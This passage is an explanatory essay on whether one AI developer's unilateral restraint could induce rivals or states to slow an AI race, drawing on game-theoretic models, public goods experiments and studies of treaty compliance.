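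The condition applies with or without a treaty. Two developers could satisfy it through mutual observation alone. A treaty would make it easier to satisfy, because inspections would shorten *k* and sanctions would make a breach less profitable.

Repetition also increases the possible gain from a first step relative to the loss. If A restrains for one quarter while B races, A gets 0 instead of 1. If B then joins, both get 3 instead of 1 in every later quarter, and with *d* at 0.9 that improvement is worth 18 to A today. On these numbers, A should try even if it thinks B has only a 6 percent chance of joining. But this assumes that A can resume racing after one quarter without lasting damage, which is doubtful if a few months make up most of its lead.

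### A prize that ends the game

Rivals could not punish a developer that used the detection lag to build a system that put it permanently beyond their reach. In the example, restraint forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30. A developer would therefore be tempted by a secret training run that won the race within the lag if the prize was worth more than 30 today, whatever penalty its rivals had planned.

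A game's ending need not cause this difficulty if the players don't control it. Fearon notes that a last period need not unravel cooperation, for instance when the players don't all know its date. If an outside event had a 10 percent chance of ending the competition in any quarter, the weight on the next quarter would fall from 0.9 to 0.81, and the tolerable lag would fall from six quarters to three. Mutual restraint could survive that serious loss, but it is harder to sustain when a developer can end the competition through its own breach.

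*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether AI offers such a prize. A race needs a clearly defined goal, and countries don't race for GDP. The paper argues that losing would be much less frightening if AI didn't give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Competition would then continue after each new model, as it does in other industries, and rivals would have time to respond to a breach.

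*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two identical players who each want to be first. It describes a "suicide region" in which they race even though they expect a net loss from racing. The basic version assumes that knowledge about safety grows at a fixed rate that neither player can change, so it leaves out one way that leading by example might help. A leader that spent its pause on safety research and published the results could make its rivals' models safer even if none of them slowed down.

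### When others offset the leader's restraint

Environmental economists have studied unilateral restraint for decades, because pollution that crosses borders creates the same temptation to free-ride. *Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991) examines what happens when one country cuts its emissions by more than its own interest requires. If each additional tonne does less harm when total pollution is lower, other countries have less reason to cut and will emit more. For example, if another country's marginal benefit from emitting falls as fast as the marginal damage rises, it will emit one extra tonne for every two that the leader cuts, so total emissions fall by only half of the leader's cut.

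The outcome can be worse if the countries negotiate later. A country that has already made deep cuts has less to offer in return for cuts by others, and the others have seen that it will act without a deal. Hoel found that total emissions could be higher than if the country had not acted.

Other countries may also respond for reasons besides free-riding. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, add two effects that arise through trade. Polluting production can move abroad, which economists call leakage, and changes in income can alter how much people will pay for a cleaner environment. A pause in AI could cause something like leakage if customers, researchers and chip supplies moved to a less careful company. A rival could also free-ride by taking more risks because the leader's caution makes it feel safer.

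The comparison with pollution is imperfect because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, while the danger from an AI model depends on how careful its developer is. Hoel's calculation also includes nothing like the safety methods that a leader could develop during a pause and its rivals could copy.

### Why treaties can be small or shallow

The same temptation limits what a treaty can achieve. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) reasoned that because no third party can enforce an agreement between sovereign states, a treaty is stable only if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. He concluded that such treaties often achieve little beyond what countries would do anyway.

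The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has published a worked example of Barrett's model in which ten identical countries can reduce pollution. If a country cuts its own pollution by *q* units and all ten together cut theirs by *Q*, its net benefit is 10*Q* − 0.125*q*². Treaty members choose the cut that maximizes their combined net benefit. Each country outside the treaty maximizes only its own, which leads it to cut 40 units. Without a treaty, every country therefore cuts 40 units and has a net benefit of 3,800.

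| Members | Cut by each member | Benefit to each member | Benefit to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | None outside |

A third country can join without losing anything, because it gets 4,600 either way. A fourth would get 5,600 as a member and 6,200 as an outsider, so it stays out. The treaty stops at three members and achieves about 12 percent of the gain from full cooperation.

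A lone leader does worse in this model. If one country cut 120 units without a treaty, the other nine would still cut 40 each. The leader's benefit would fall from 3,800 to 3,000, while each of the others would gain 800. A treaty member that makes the same cut gets 4,600 because two other countries also cut 120. If one of the three left, the other two would reduce their cuts to 80. This threat holds the treaty together, and a leader that cuts unconditionally gives it up.

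In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett explains why large treaties tend to be shallow. Punishing a country usually hurts the countries that do the punishing, so threats of small punishments are believable but threats of very large ones often are not. Countries may respond by asking so little of each other that everyone signs. Barrett adds that cooperation is often hardest when it would bring the largest gains, because the temptation to free-ride is also largest then.

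This pessimism applies less to AI if only two governments matter. In the FAO example, a treaty between two identical countries includes both of them and achieves full cooperation. But the United States and China are not identical, and a third country could become important if they stopped and it did not. A treaty can also change the incentive to join. The Montreal Protocol on ozone threatened outsiders with trade restrictions, and Barrett argues that such sanctions can make each country prefer to join once enough others have. MIRI's draft treaty would similarly deny outsiders AI chips.

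### How much restraint a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race between *n* teams. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so caution lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

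When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster with *n* teams is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), where *e* is the enmity between them, or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity reduces these chances to zero and 60 percent. More teams make the race more dangerous because each has a smaller chance of winning, and therefore less to lose from lowering its standards.

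Information about capabilities can increase the danger too. With two teams and the same values of *μ* and *e*, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent when the teams know their own capabilities or everyone's. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 would choose a safety level of 0.2, because the second team could overtake a more cautious leader. Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams can reduce the risk instead of raising it when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal.

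This result concerns knowledge of how close rivals are, which can frighten a leader into taking risks. It does not count against verifying whether a rival has kept a promise, which makes mutual restraint easier. A company that publishes its capability measurements, as OpenAI did with its perplexity results, may have both effects. The model has no promises to verify, because each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what another does.

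The size of the lead is also central to two models from 2026. One of them, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, models two states choosing between racing and pausing. Its variables are the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, and uncertainty about the technology. A leading state may be able to pause from a position of strength, while a trailing state is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

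*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), written after Amodei's September essay, examines when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without government involvement. At every moment, each company chooses a development speed between zero and one. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises steadily but more slowly than full-speed development. In the paper's "pacing profile", the leader races until it is a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses. The follower keeps racing until it catches up. Once they are level, both pause if they are not too far above the threshold.

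For example, suppose the threshold rises by half a unit a month and a racing company advances by one unit a month. The leader is at 12, and the follower and the threshold are both at 10. If the leader pauses, the follower catches up after two months, when the threshold is at 11. Both can then wait two more months for the threshold to reach 12. So a rival that speeds up while the leader waits might still join in later restraint. But the leader gives up its entire lead before anyone joins it, which a government worried about China would find hard to accept.

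### A sacrifice as evidence

*Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (Hermalin, 1998) considers a team whose leader alone knows how much everyone would gain from working hard. She wants the others to work hard in any case, so they have reason to doubt what she tells them. She can convince them by doing something that would not be worth her while if she were lying. *Leadership in Teams*, which reports an experiment on the theory, distinguishes leading by example, where followers see how hard the leader works before choosing their own effort, from leading by sacrifice, where the leader gives up part of her own payoff.

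An AI company has a similar credibility problem when it warns that the next generation of models is dangerous, because it would benefit from its rivals slowing down whether or not the warning was true. Suppose a delay costs the company 10, and its rivals will slow down if they find the delay convincing. Their slowdown is worth 6 to the company in extra sales if the models are safe, and 30 if they are dangerous, because it also reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Only a company that believes in the danger would delay at a cost of 10, so the rivals can learn from the delay. But if the extra sales alone were worth 12, a company with safe models would delay too, and its rivals would learn nothing.

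Karpf's suspicion of Amodei is that Anthropic was winning when it asked others to slow down. In game-theoretic terms, he doubts that Anthropic gave up anything by asking. An actual delay would be better evidence than an essay, but only if Anthropic could otherwise have used the time profitably.

Evidence of danger can change whether a rival prefers to race. In the earlier example with a catastrophe worth −20, a rival that puts the risk at 5 percent expects 3.75 from racing while the leader holds back. If the leader's sacrifice convinces the rival that the risk is 10 percent, its expected payoff from racing falls to 2.5, below the 3 from joint restraint. Hoel's calculation leaves out this possibility because the countries in it already know how harmful the pollution is. If one country's cut revealed that the damage was worse than the others had thought, they might cut more as well.

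The followers in Hermalin's model, however, share in the team's output, so good news about the work gives them a reason to do more of it. An AI company that learns of a danger in a rival's models may conclude that the rival trained them badly and that its own are safe. To persuade other companies to hold back, the leader needs evidence of a risk that they recognise in their own work.

### Building trust in steps

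A rival may believe that frontier AI is dangerous and still wonder whether the leader would take advantage of the rival's restraint. The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. He applied the idea to Mikhail Gorbachev's policies at the end of the Cold War.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) models two states that meet twice, each unsure whether the other is benign or hostile. Benign states get 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other side, and hostile states get the reverse. Both types get 0 if neither side cooperates and −1 if they cooperate alone. If the stakes of the first meeting are too low compared with the second, a hostile state will cooperate to win trust and exploit it later. If they are too high, a benign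 state will not risk cooperating. In between, only benign states cooperate at the first meeting, so cooperation proves good intentions.

The right size for the first step depends on trust, the probability *t* that the other state is benign. With these payoffs, and with *t* below one half, the first meeting must have between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) times the weight of the second. That range is 40 to 67 percent if *t* is 20 percent, and 20 to 25 percent if *t* is 10 percent. Some suitable step always exists, which is Kydd's main reason for optimism, but the range becomes very narrow when trust is low. In Yoder and Haynes' experiment, people cooperated less often than the model predicts.

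The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical way of holding back first in the early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their nuclear arsenals. He wanted one side to announce a series of small conciliatory steps, carry them out on schedule and invite the other to respond. It would keep the ability to defend itself throughout and take larger steps if the other side reciprocated. It would also continue for a while without a response, because a suspicious opponent might dismiss the first step as a trick.

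In Kydd's model, very small first steps may prove little because a hostile state can easily match them and wait for a better opportunity. For an AI company, publishing a safety report might be too small a step, and a year without training might be too large a risk. A delay of a few weeks could fall between the two, depending on how much those weeks matter.

### Voluntary to join, costly to break

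Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, combine free choice with penalties. In their model, two developers race towards a large prize. A developer that takes precautions pays for them and moves at speed 1. One that ignores them moves at a higher speed *s* but has a probability *p* of a disaster that destroys all its gains. When the race is short, the risk falls into one of three zones:

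- If *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), developers choose safety by themselves and everyone is better off.
- If *p* is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), safety would be better for both together, but unsafe development spreads.
- If *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*, unsafe development spreads and is also better for both together.

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the middle zone covers risks from 33 to 78 percent. Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other to act safely. The promise takes effect only if both make it, and a developer that breaks it can face a penalty that slows its development. A developer that never promised faces no penalty.

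In one possible strategy, conditional commitment, a developer acts safely if its rival has also committed, acts unsafely if the rival hasn't, and punishes a rival that breaks its word. This strategy does best in the lower part of the middle zone, where safety would otherwise fail. At higher risks, most developers act safely without any commitment. The penalty has to be effective. Developers act safely more often when the punisher slows itself by only 0.3 to slow the cheat by 1 than when both slow by 1. In the second case, some developers promise safety and then cheat. Penalties from an outside institution have broadly similar effects.

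These results support voluntary entry, but not promises that developers can break without penalty. They also depend on the model's assumption that a disaster destroys only the gains of the developer that took the risk. This is why unsafe development can be the better outcome at a risk of 30 percent, which few people would accept for a catastrophe that harmed everyone. If disasters also hurt rivals and the public, penalties would be unnecessary in fewer cases. The model also assumes a population of 100 developers that imitate whichever strategies have done well, but there are few companies at the AI frontier, and they may not survive a failed experiment.

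### When each side waits for the other

A conditional commitment can produce mutual restraint where an unconditional example fails. If A binds itself in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma to do whatever B does, B gets 3 by holding back and 1 by racing, because A will match its choice. B therefore holds back, and so does A. If A had promised to hold back regardless of B's choice, B would have raced and received 5.

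But B has to believe the promise. Once B has held back, A would get 5 by breaking its word and only 3 by keeping it. A law, a valuable reputation or the prospect of later punishment could hold A to its promise. If none of these exists, B has no reason to believe it.

Another difficulty arises when both developers make the promise. If each promises to stop once the other has stopped, they keep their promises whether both stop or both race forever. To get from racing to stopping, one of them has to stop first, or both have to agree to stop on the same date.

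With more developers, the result can depend on a single participant. Suppose five developers will pause once at least 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others, respectively, have done so. The first pauses on its own, the second follows its example, and eventually all five pause without a treaty. If the first developer instead needed one other to pause before it, none would pause, even though the other four were as willing as before.

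But if the numbers were 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4, only two developers would pause. All five would still be willing to pause if the others did, and an agreement with a common starting date could get them to do so together. An example can therefore fail even when no developer wants to free-ride. Anthropic's promise to slow down if other leading developers verifiably do the same corresponds to a high number, since it requires nearly everyone else to act. Its unconditional six-week delay corresponds to zero, though it is a much smaller commitment.

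The parties may also disagree about the terms. Fearon models two states that both prefer either of two deals to none, but favor different ones. Each holds out, hoping the other will give in. For example, a freeze at current capabilities would preserve the American lead, while a common ceiling above both countries' current models would let China catch up. Both governments might prefer either deal to an unrestricted race and still spend years arguing over which to adopt.

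When states care more about the future, an agreement is easier to enforce, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms. Suppose the better deal is worth *x* to a state and the worse one *y*, the two states lose *c*₁ and *c*₂ from having no agreement, and both discount the future at rate *r*. If neither gives in at once, the expected delay is (*x* − *y*)/(*r*(1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*))). With *x* at 0.7, *y* at 0.3, both losses at 1 and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the states take about a year and a half to agree. If they care more about the future and discount it at 5 percent, they take about three years.

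A leader that moves first could end this kind of delay by accepting terms its rival likes. It could also encourage the rival to wait for further concessions, as Hoel's result on negotiations suggests. Much depends on whether the leader can withdraw its restraint if the rival does not respond. A pause with a clear end date gives the rival a chance to respond without a permanent concession from the leader.

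### What the models disagree about

Much of the disagreement depends on what a rival wants once the leader has stopped. Benign states in Kydd's model prefer mutual cooperation to taking advantage of each other, while countries in Barrett's model would rather let others do the work. Chinese officials and the executives of an American company could resemble either. They may also change their minds, since someone who comes to see superintelligence as a serious danger to their own country has less reason to want to win the race.

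The models also differ in what the leader's action can change. In Hermalin's and Kydd's models, people are uncertain about the facts or about each other, so a leader's sacrifice can change their beliefs. In the FAO example, countries have nothing to learn from a lone leader, whose action changes only the amount of pollution. Unilateral restraint is therefore most promising when the leader has convincing private evidence of danger or when its rivals underestimate its willingness to cooperate. If rivals already understand the danger and the leader's willingness to cooperate but still want to race, a longer pause is unlikely to persuade them.

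The detection-lag condition depends on rivals having a chance to respond, and in models with a decisive prize they have little or none. A short lag is useful in both cases. But if the prize is decisive, the lag has to be shorter than the time a secret project needs to win, even if the usual condition would allow a longer one.

Finally, the models differ in what players can do to a cheater. In Fearon's model, states can only stop cooperating, while in Han and colleagues' model, developers can slow the cheater down. An AI company has few lawful ways to slow a rival, but a government that controls the supply of advanced chips could do it by withholding them.

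## Laboratory experiments on leading by example

Economists have tested leadership by example by paying volunteers, mostly university students, to play simple games in which they can help or exploit one another. Because the experimenter decides who moves first and what everyone knows, any difference in behavior between groups with and without a leader is very probably due to the leader. A leader's effect is much harder to establish among companies or governments.

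### The public goods game

Most of these experiments use the public goods game. In a common version, four players each receive 20 tokens, which the experimenter later exchanges for money. Each player decides how many tokens to put into a shared project and keeps the rest. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player, including those who put in nothing.

Each contributed token therefore produces 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.4 to the contributor, who loses a net 0.6 whatever the others do.

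| A player gives | Each of the other three gives | The player ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 44 |
| 20 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 | 0 | 8 |

If all four players care only about their own earnings, they contribute nothing and end with 20 tokens each, although each could have had 32. Contributing resembles holding back a training run, and keeping the tokens is free-riding.

In the versions with a leader, one player contributes first, and the others see the amount before they choose. The leader usually cannot give orders, rewards or penalties. Selfish followers would still give nothing, as in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so any effect of the leader must come from something other than simple self-interest, or from what the followers learn.

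### Who follows and who free-rides

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, had 44 students in Zurich play this game only once, so nobody could profit from a good reputation. Each student filled in a table stating how much they would give if the others gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. One randomly chosen member of each group then had to contribute the amount stated in their table, so the students had a reason to fill it in honestly.

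Half of the students, 22 in all, were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Only four of them matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less. Thirteen students, or about 30 percent, gave nothing whatever the others did. Another six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

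A leader can therefore expect some people to follow partway and others not at all. A few people may even give less when the example is very generous. Fischbacher and colleagues used these results to explain why contributions usually fall when groups play repeatedly. If each player gave 80 percent of the previous round's average, for instance, an average of 10 tokens would drop to about 3 after five rounds. They concluded that stable cooperation was very unlikely among anonymous players, even though conditional cooperators outnumbered free-riders.

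### How much a leader adds

In *Leading-by-Example*, Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2021) combined data from 14 experiments in which a randomly chosen player contributed first and the groups stayed together throughout. Eleven of the experiments also had groups without a leader, allowing a comparison across 369 groups. Players gave on average 38 percent of their tokens without a leader and 51 percent with one. After adjusting for differences between the experiments, Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimated that having a leader raised contributions by 11 percentage points.

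This is a real improvement, but it closes only about a fifth of the gap between what leaderless groups contributed and full contribution. Results varied across experiments, and several found no clear effect.

Leaders gave 60 percent of their tokens and followers gave 48 percent, so leaders earned less than followers. In the four-player game above, these averages would leave the leader with 24.3 tokens and each follower with 26.7, compared with 24.5 for each member of a leaderless group. The leader would earn almost as much as without leadership, and the gain would go to the followers. That may explain why few would volunteer to lead, though it also suggests that leading need not bring a large loss.

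Followers gave about 0.7 tokens more for each extra token the leader gave. This figure probably overstates the leader's influence, because leaders also respond to their groups and give more when they expect cooperation.

The evidence on whether the effect lasts is weaker. Contributions fell by about 0.9 percentage points a round without a leader and by about 0.4 with one, but the difference is no longer statistically significant if one of the eleven experiments is left out. Leaders did not cut their contributions faster than followers. An example seems to matter from the start, since *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2014) reports that leaders strongly influenced followers' initial beliefs and contributions. None of these experiments lasted more than 20 rounds, and players completed each in a single sitting.

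### Holding back from doing harm

A public bad game is closer to a slowdown in AI, because its players cooperate by refraining from something harmful. Van der Heijden and Moxnes (2000), in *Leadership and following in a public bad experiment*, ran one with nine groups of five Norwegian business students. A token invested in a polluting project earned the investor 0.3 more than a token in a clean one, but cost every member of the group, including the investor, 0.1. Each player therefore gained 0.2 by polluting with one more token, while the other four together lost 0.4. In each round, a player earned 8 if nobody polluted, 4 if everyone polluted as much as possible, and nothing if the other four did but the player stayed clean.

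The leader in this game loses by restraint unless each follower matches at least half of it. The leader loses 0.2 by giving up one polluting token and gets 0.2 back if each of the four followers gives up half a token in response. The same threshold applies in the four-player public goods game.

Van der Heijden and Moxnes found that leaders influenced followers on average. They designed their experiment partly in response to Hoel's pessimistic calculation about unilateral pollution cuts, which excluded the possibility that one country's cut might inspire similar cuts elsewhere.

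In *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* (Moxnes and van der Heijden, 2003), twelve groups of five played ten rounds with a leader and ten without, in varying order. According to the working-paper version, followers invested 15 percent less in the public bad when a leader set a good example, and the groups earned more in total. This reduction is measurable, but far from the near-total restraint that a treaty banning large training runs would demand.

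*Leading by example* (2003) reports a related experiment comparing leaders who lost as much by holding back as their followers did with leaders who lost nothing. Leaders held back more when they lost nothing by it, but followers responded somewhat more strongly when leaders lost something. A company that wants others to copy it may therefore get a weaker response to the measures it finds easiest to adopt.

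### When only the leader knows the danger

In all the experiments described so far, everyone knew what cooperation was worth. Hermalin's theory requires a leader who knows more than the followers and makes a sacrifice that proves this private information is true. *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) tested the idea with 192 students at the University of Nottingham.

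The students played 18 rounds in pairs, changing partners each round. A player could take 40 pence or choose a shared option that paid both players the same amount, equally likely to be 0, 30 or 60 pence. At 60 pence, the shared option was the better choice for any player. Self-interest and the common interest conflicted only at 30 pence, when choosing the shared option cost the player 10 pence but raised the pair's total by 20. Potters and colleagues varied whether the follower knew the value and whether the follower saw the leader's choice.

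| Share choosing the shared option when it paid 30 pence | Leader's choice hidden | Leader's choice visible |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders, when only they knew the value | 15% | 75% |
| Followers, when only leaders knew the value | 29% | 64% |
| Leaders, when both knew the value | 16% | 27% |
| Followers, when both knew the value | 27% | 9% |

When only the leader knew the value, making the leader's choice visible raised total contributions over all rounds by about 50 percent. Followers copied a leader's contribution 81 percent of the time, and both players earned more. When both knew the value, visibility made no significant difference to total contributions. In that case, when the value was 30 pence, followers copied a leader's contribution only a third of the time. Most leaders contributed nothing at that value, and no follower contributed after seeing a leader refuse.

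Followers had a selfish reason to copy an informed leader. If the leader contributed, the shared option was probably worth 30 or 60 pence, an average of 45, which is more than the 40 pence a follower got by not contributing. Some followers therefore gave up money they would have kept if they had known the value was only 30. In the same way, an AI company's costly delay might persuade a rival to delay too, even if the rival would do so only for a grave danger and not for a moderate one, as long as it couldn't tell which danger it faced.

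However, the experiment made leaders more trustworthy than AI companies are. When the shared option was worthless, the follower's contribution would have paid the leader nothing, so the leader had no reason to mislead the follower. An AI company may gain sales if its rivals slow down, so those rivals have more reason to doubt its example than the followers did.

Leadership failed when both players knew the value, which seems to conflict with Eisenkopf and Kölpin's average. One likely reason is that Potters and colleagues changed the pairs after every round, while the groups in the combined data stayed together, so cooperation could build up. AI developers also face the same rivals year after year, so an example might have some effect even after the danger is common knowledge. The case for leading by example is still stronger while the leader knows something about the danger that the others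 don't.

### Adding penalties or a binding rule

In *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007) let some leaders exclude members from the group. Leadership raised contributions even without this power, but raised them more when leaders could exclude free-riders. When groups had to install a leader themselves, only a minority succeeded, even though groups with leaders did much better. This is a warning about participation, since a group can fail to arrange leadership that would benefit it.

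They also found no significant difference between groups with one leader throughout and groups whose members took turns leading. In the data that Eisenkopf and Kölpin combined, however, groups with changing leaders gave about 13 to 17 percentage points less. It is therefore doubtful that AI companies could sustain restraint by taking turns to pause.

Other experiments let ordinary players punish one another. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that people punished free-riders heavily even when it cost them money and gained them nothing. The further a player fell below the group's standard, the more heavily the others punished that player. Cooperation in public goods experiments generally declines over time unless players have a means of enforcement like this.

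This willingness to punish partly answers Barrett's doubt that states will carry out threats that hurt themselves. But a student's choice to give up a few coins to punish a stranger is weak evidence that a government would give up valuable trade to punish another state. The record of sanctions in real treaties is better evidence.

A binding rule changes each player's choice from how much to give to how much everyone must give. If all four players in the original game must give the same amount *x*, each ends with 20 − *x* + 0.4 × 4*x*, or 20 + 0.6*x*. A selfish player who would never contribute voluntarily would therefore vote for the full 20 tokens. The rule guarantees each player that the other three will contribute, which no leader's example can do.

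But this result depends on who benefits and who joins. A player who received only 0.2 from each token in the project would lose 0.2 for every token the rule required of each player, and would vote against it. If three players bound themselves to give everything and the fourth stayed out, the three would end with 24 tokens each and the outsider with 44. As in Barrett's model, the outsider would have no selfish reason to join. A treaty on AI would face the first problem if China expected to gain less from restraint than the United States, and the second if a third country saw an advantage in staying out.

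### A catastrophe beyond an unknown threshold

In the games above, each contribution adds the same benefit. The danger from AI may be different, with little harm up to a certain point and catastrophe beyond it. This changes the incentives, as in a variant of the four-player game where the project pays nothing, but everyone loses all their remaining tokens unless the group contributes enough.

If the players know that 40 tokens are enough and each expects the others to give 10, each does best to give 10. Anyone who gives less saves a few tokens but loses everything because the group falls short. This is something like an assurance game, and a leader who visibly gives 10 tokens can show the others which outcome to aim for.

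Not knowing the threshold undermines this. If the required total is equally likely to be any whole number from 21 to 60, each additional token reduces the chance of catastrophe by only 2.5 percentage points. In that case, a player who expects the others to give 10 each does best to give 5. Selfish players who do contribute settle at 8 tokens each, for a total of 32 and a 30 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. The group would do best if each player gave 12.5, which would raise that chance to 75 percent.

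These figures are for selfish players, and real people may behave better or worse. If MIRI's team is right that the danger point is unpredictable, the AI case looks more like the second version. An agreed limit could give developers a common target even if nobody knew exactly where the danger began. A leader could propose such a target by example, but each rival would still be tempted to go slightly further.

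### From students to AI developers

The stakes in these experiments were small. Students earned about $21 on average in Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment and less than £12 in that of Potters and colleagues. A student can match a leader out of fairness for a few dollars. An executive who gave up months of revenue for the same reason would have to explain it to investors, and a president would have to explain a similar sacrifice to voters and generals. All 14 experiments in the combined data also took place in Europe or the United States, so they offer little guidance on how Chinese companies or officials would respond.

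The small number of frontier developers is more encouraging, because an example seems to work best among very few actors. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's estimates imply that a leader adds about 17 percentage points in a group of three, 11 in a group of four and almost nothing in a group of six. This decline is uncertain, since only two of the eleven experiments used groups of six.

Even so, a small group may contain someone who will not follow. If each of four rivals independently had a 30 percent chance of being a free-rider, the rate found in Zurich, there would be only about a 24 percent chance that all four were open to following. One careless AI developer could cause a catastrophe, whereas one free-rider in a public goods game only somewhat reduces everyone's earnings.

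In the laboratory, a leader can also recover when others don't follow, because each round begins with a fresh supply of tokens and no player can use earlier winnings to shut the others out. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about AI companies if one company could win an advantage that ends the competition.

Finally, followers in these games know exactly what the leader gave, because the experimenter tells them. Van der Heijden and Moxnes even showed the players every individual decision from the previous round, so nobody could promise 20 tokens and secretly contribute 5. A conditional cooperator at a rival AI company would first have to find out whether the leader had stopped training, and the leader would have to find out whether anyone had followed. The laboratory results therefore don't show how people would respond to restraint they have to take on trust.

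## Statistical studies of treaties and voluntary programmes

Experimenters can assign leaders to groups at random, but countries and companies decide for themselves whether to join a treaty or make a pledge. Whatever makes them join may also make them behave well, so researchers studying real agreements must separate the effect of an agreement from what its members would have done without it.

### Members who would have complied anyway

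Suppose a treaty bans a harmful practice and 100 states decide whether to sign it. Forty of them would avoid the practice with or without a treaty, and 60 would not. Thirty-six of the 40 sign, and so do nine of the 60, for the good publicity. If the treaty changes nobody's behaviour, 36 of the 45 members (80 percent) avoid the practice, compared with 4 of the 55 non-members (7 percent). A researcher who simply compared members with non-members would conclude that the treaty raised the share avoiding the practice by 73 percentage points, when it had no effect.

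Researchers call this the selection problem. A treaty can still change behaviour. If the treaty also led three of the nine reluctant members to give up the practice, compliance among members would rise to 87 percent. The treaty would then have raised compliance by 7 points, though the simple comparison would show a difference of 79.

Political scientists debated this problem in relation to the International Monetary Fund. States that accept Article VIII of the fund's founding treaty commit to avoiding certain currency restrictions. Beth Simmons argued in 2000 that this commitment changed how governments behaved. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether states complied because of the commitment or because of the conditions that had led them to sign. She argued that a study has to control for every source of selection, including those a researcher cannot observe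 directly. For example, a finance minister who believes in open markets might both accept Article VIII and leave the currency alone, and no dataset would record that belief.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection bias was a problem but disputed von Stein's conclusions. A treaty can both screen its members and constrain them, as in the invented example, so evidence of screening does not count against constraint. They also argued that her statistical method relied on strong assumptions about how unobserved influences are distributed, and that selection explained little of the difference between her results and the earlier ones. The size of the treaty's effect remains in doubt because estimates of it depend partly on assumptions about factors that nobody measured.

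Comparing the same states before and after they join does not fully solve the problem either, because they may already have been changing. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, argue that studies that found improvements from human rights treaties may not have accounted for long-term trends. A study of AI pledges would have the same problem, because if developers' security was improving every year anyway, it would look better after almost any pledge.

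### High compliance with easy promises

In the 1990s Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and other scholars argued that states generally keep their treaties with little or no enforcement. They blamed most violations on vague wording, weak administrations and economic changes outside a government's control. They recommended better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency, rather than punishment. If they are right, it would not matter much who could enforce an agreement on AI.

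Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, thought that this conclusion ignored selection. Governments choose what to promise, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect everyone to break, so high compliance may mean only that they promised little. The paper compares this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts and finds no more than in a district that kept its rehearsals, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

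Downs and colleagues used a model of tariffs to show why deeper promises need more enforcement. Two states each start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them equally. If one cheats, the other raises its own tariffs for a set number of periods. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 percent. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even permanent punishment can support a cut of only about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's payoffs, but the pattern would hold wherever states gain by cheating and the gain grows quickly as promises deepen.

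The history of arms control partly fits this argument. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and the second allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Neither required much enforcement. By contrast, Downs and colleagues describe the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever and the most violated. According to a historian they cite, Japan broke it systematically and often secretly, and the United States failed to detect most of the violations. When American officials knew of or suspected a violation, domestic politics kept them from responding effectively, so better verification alone would not have helped.

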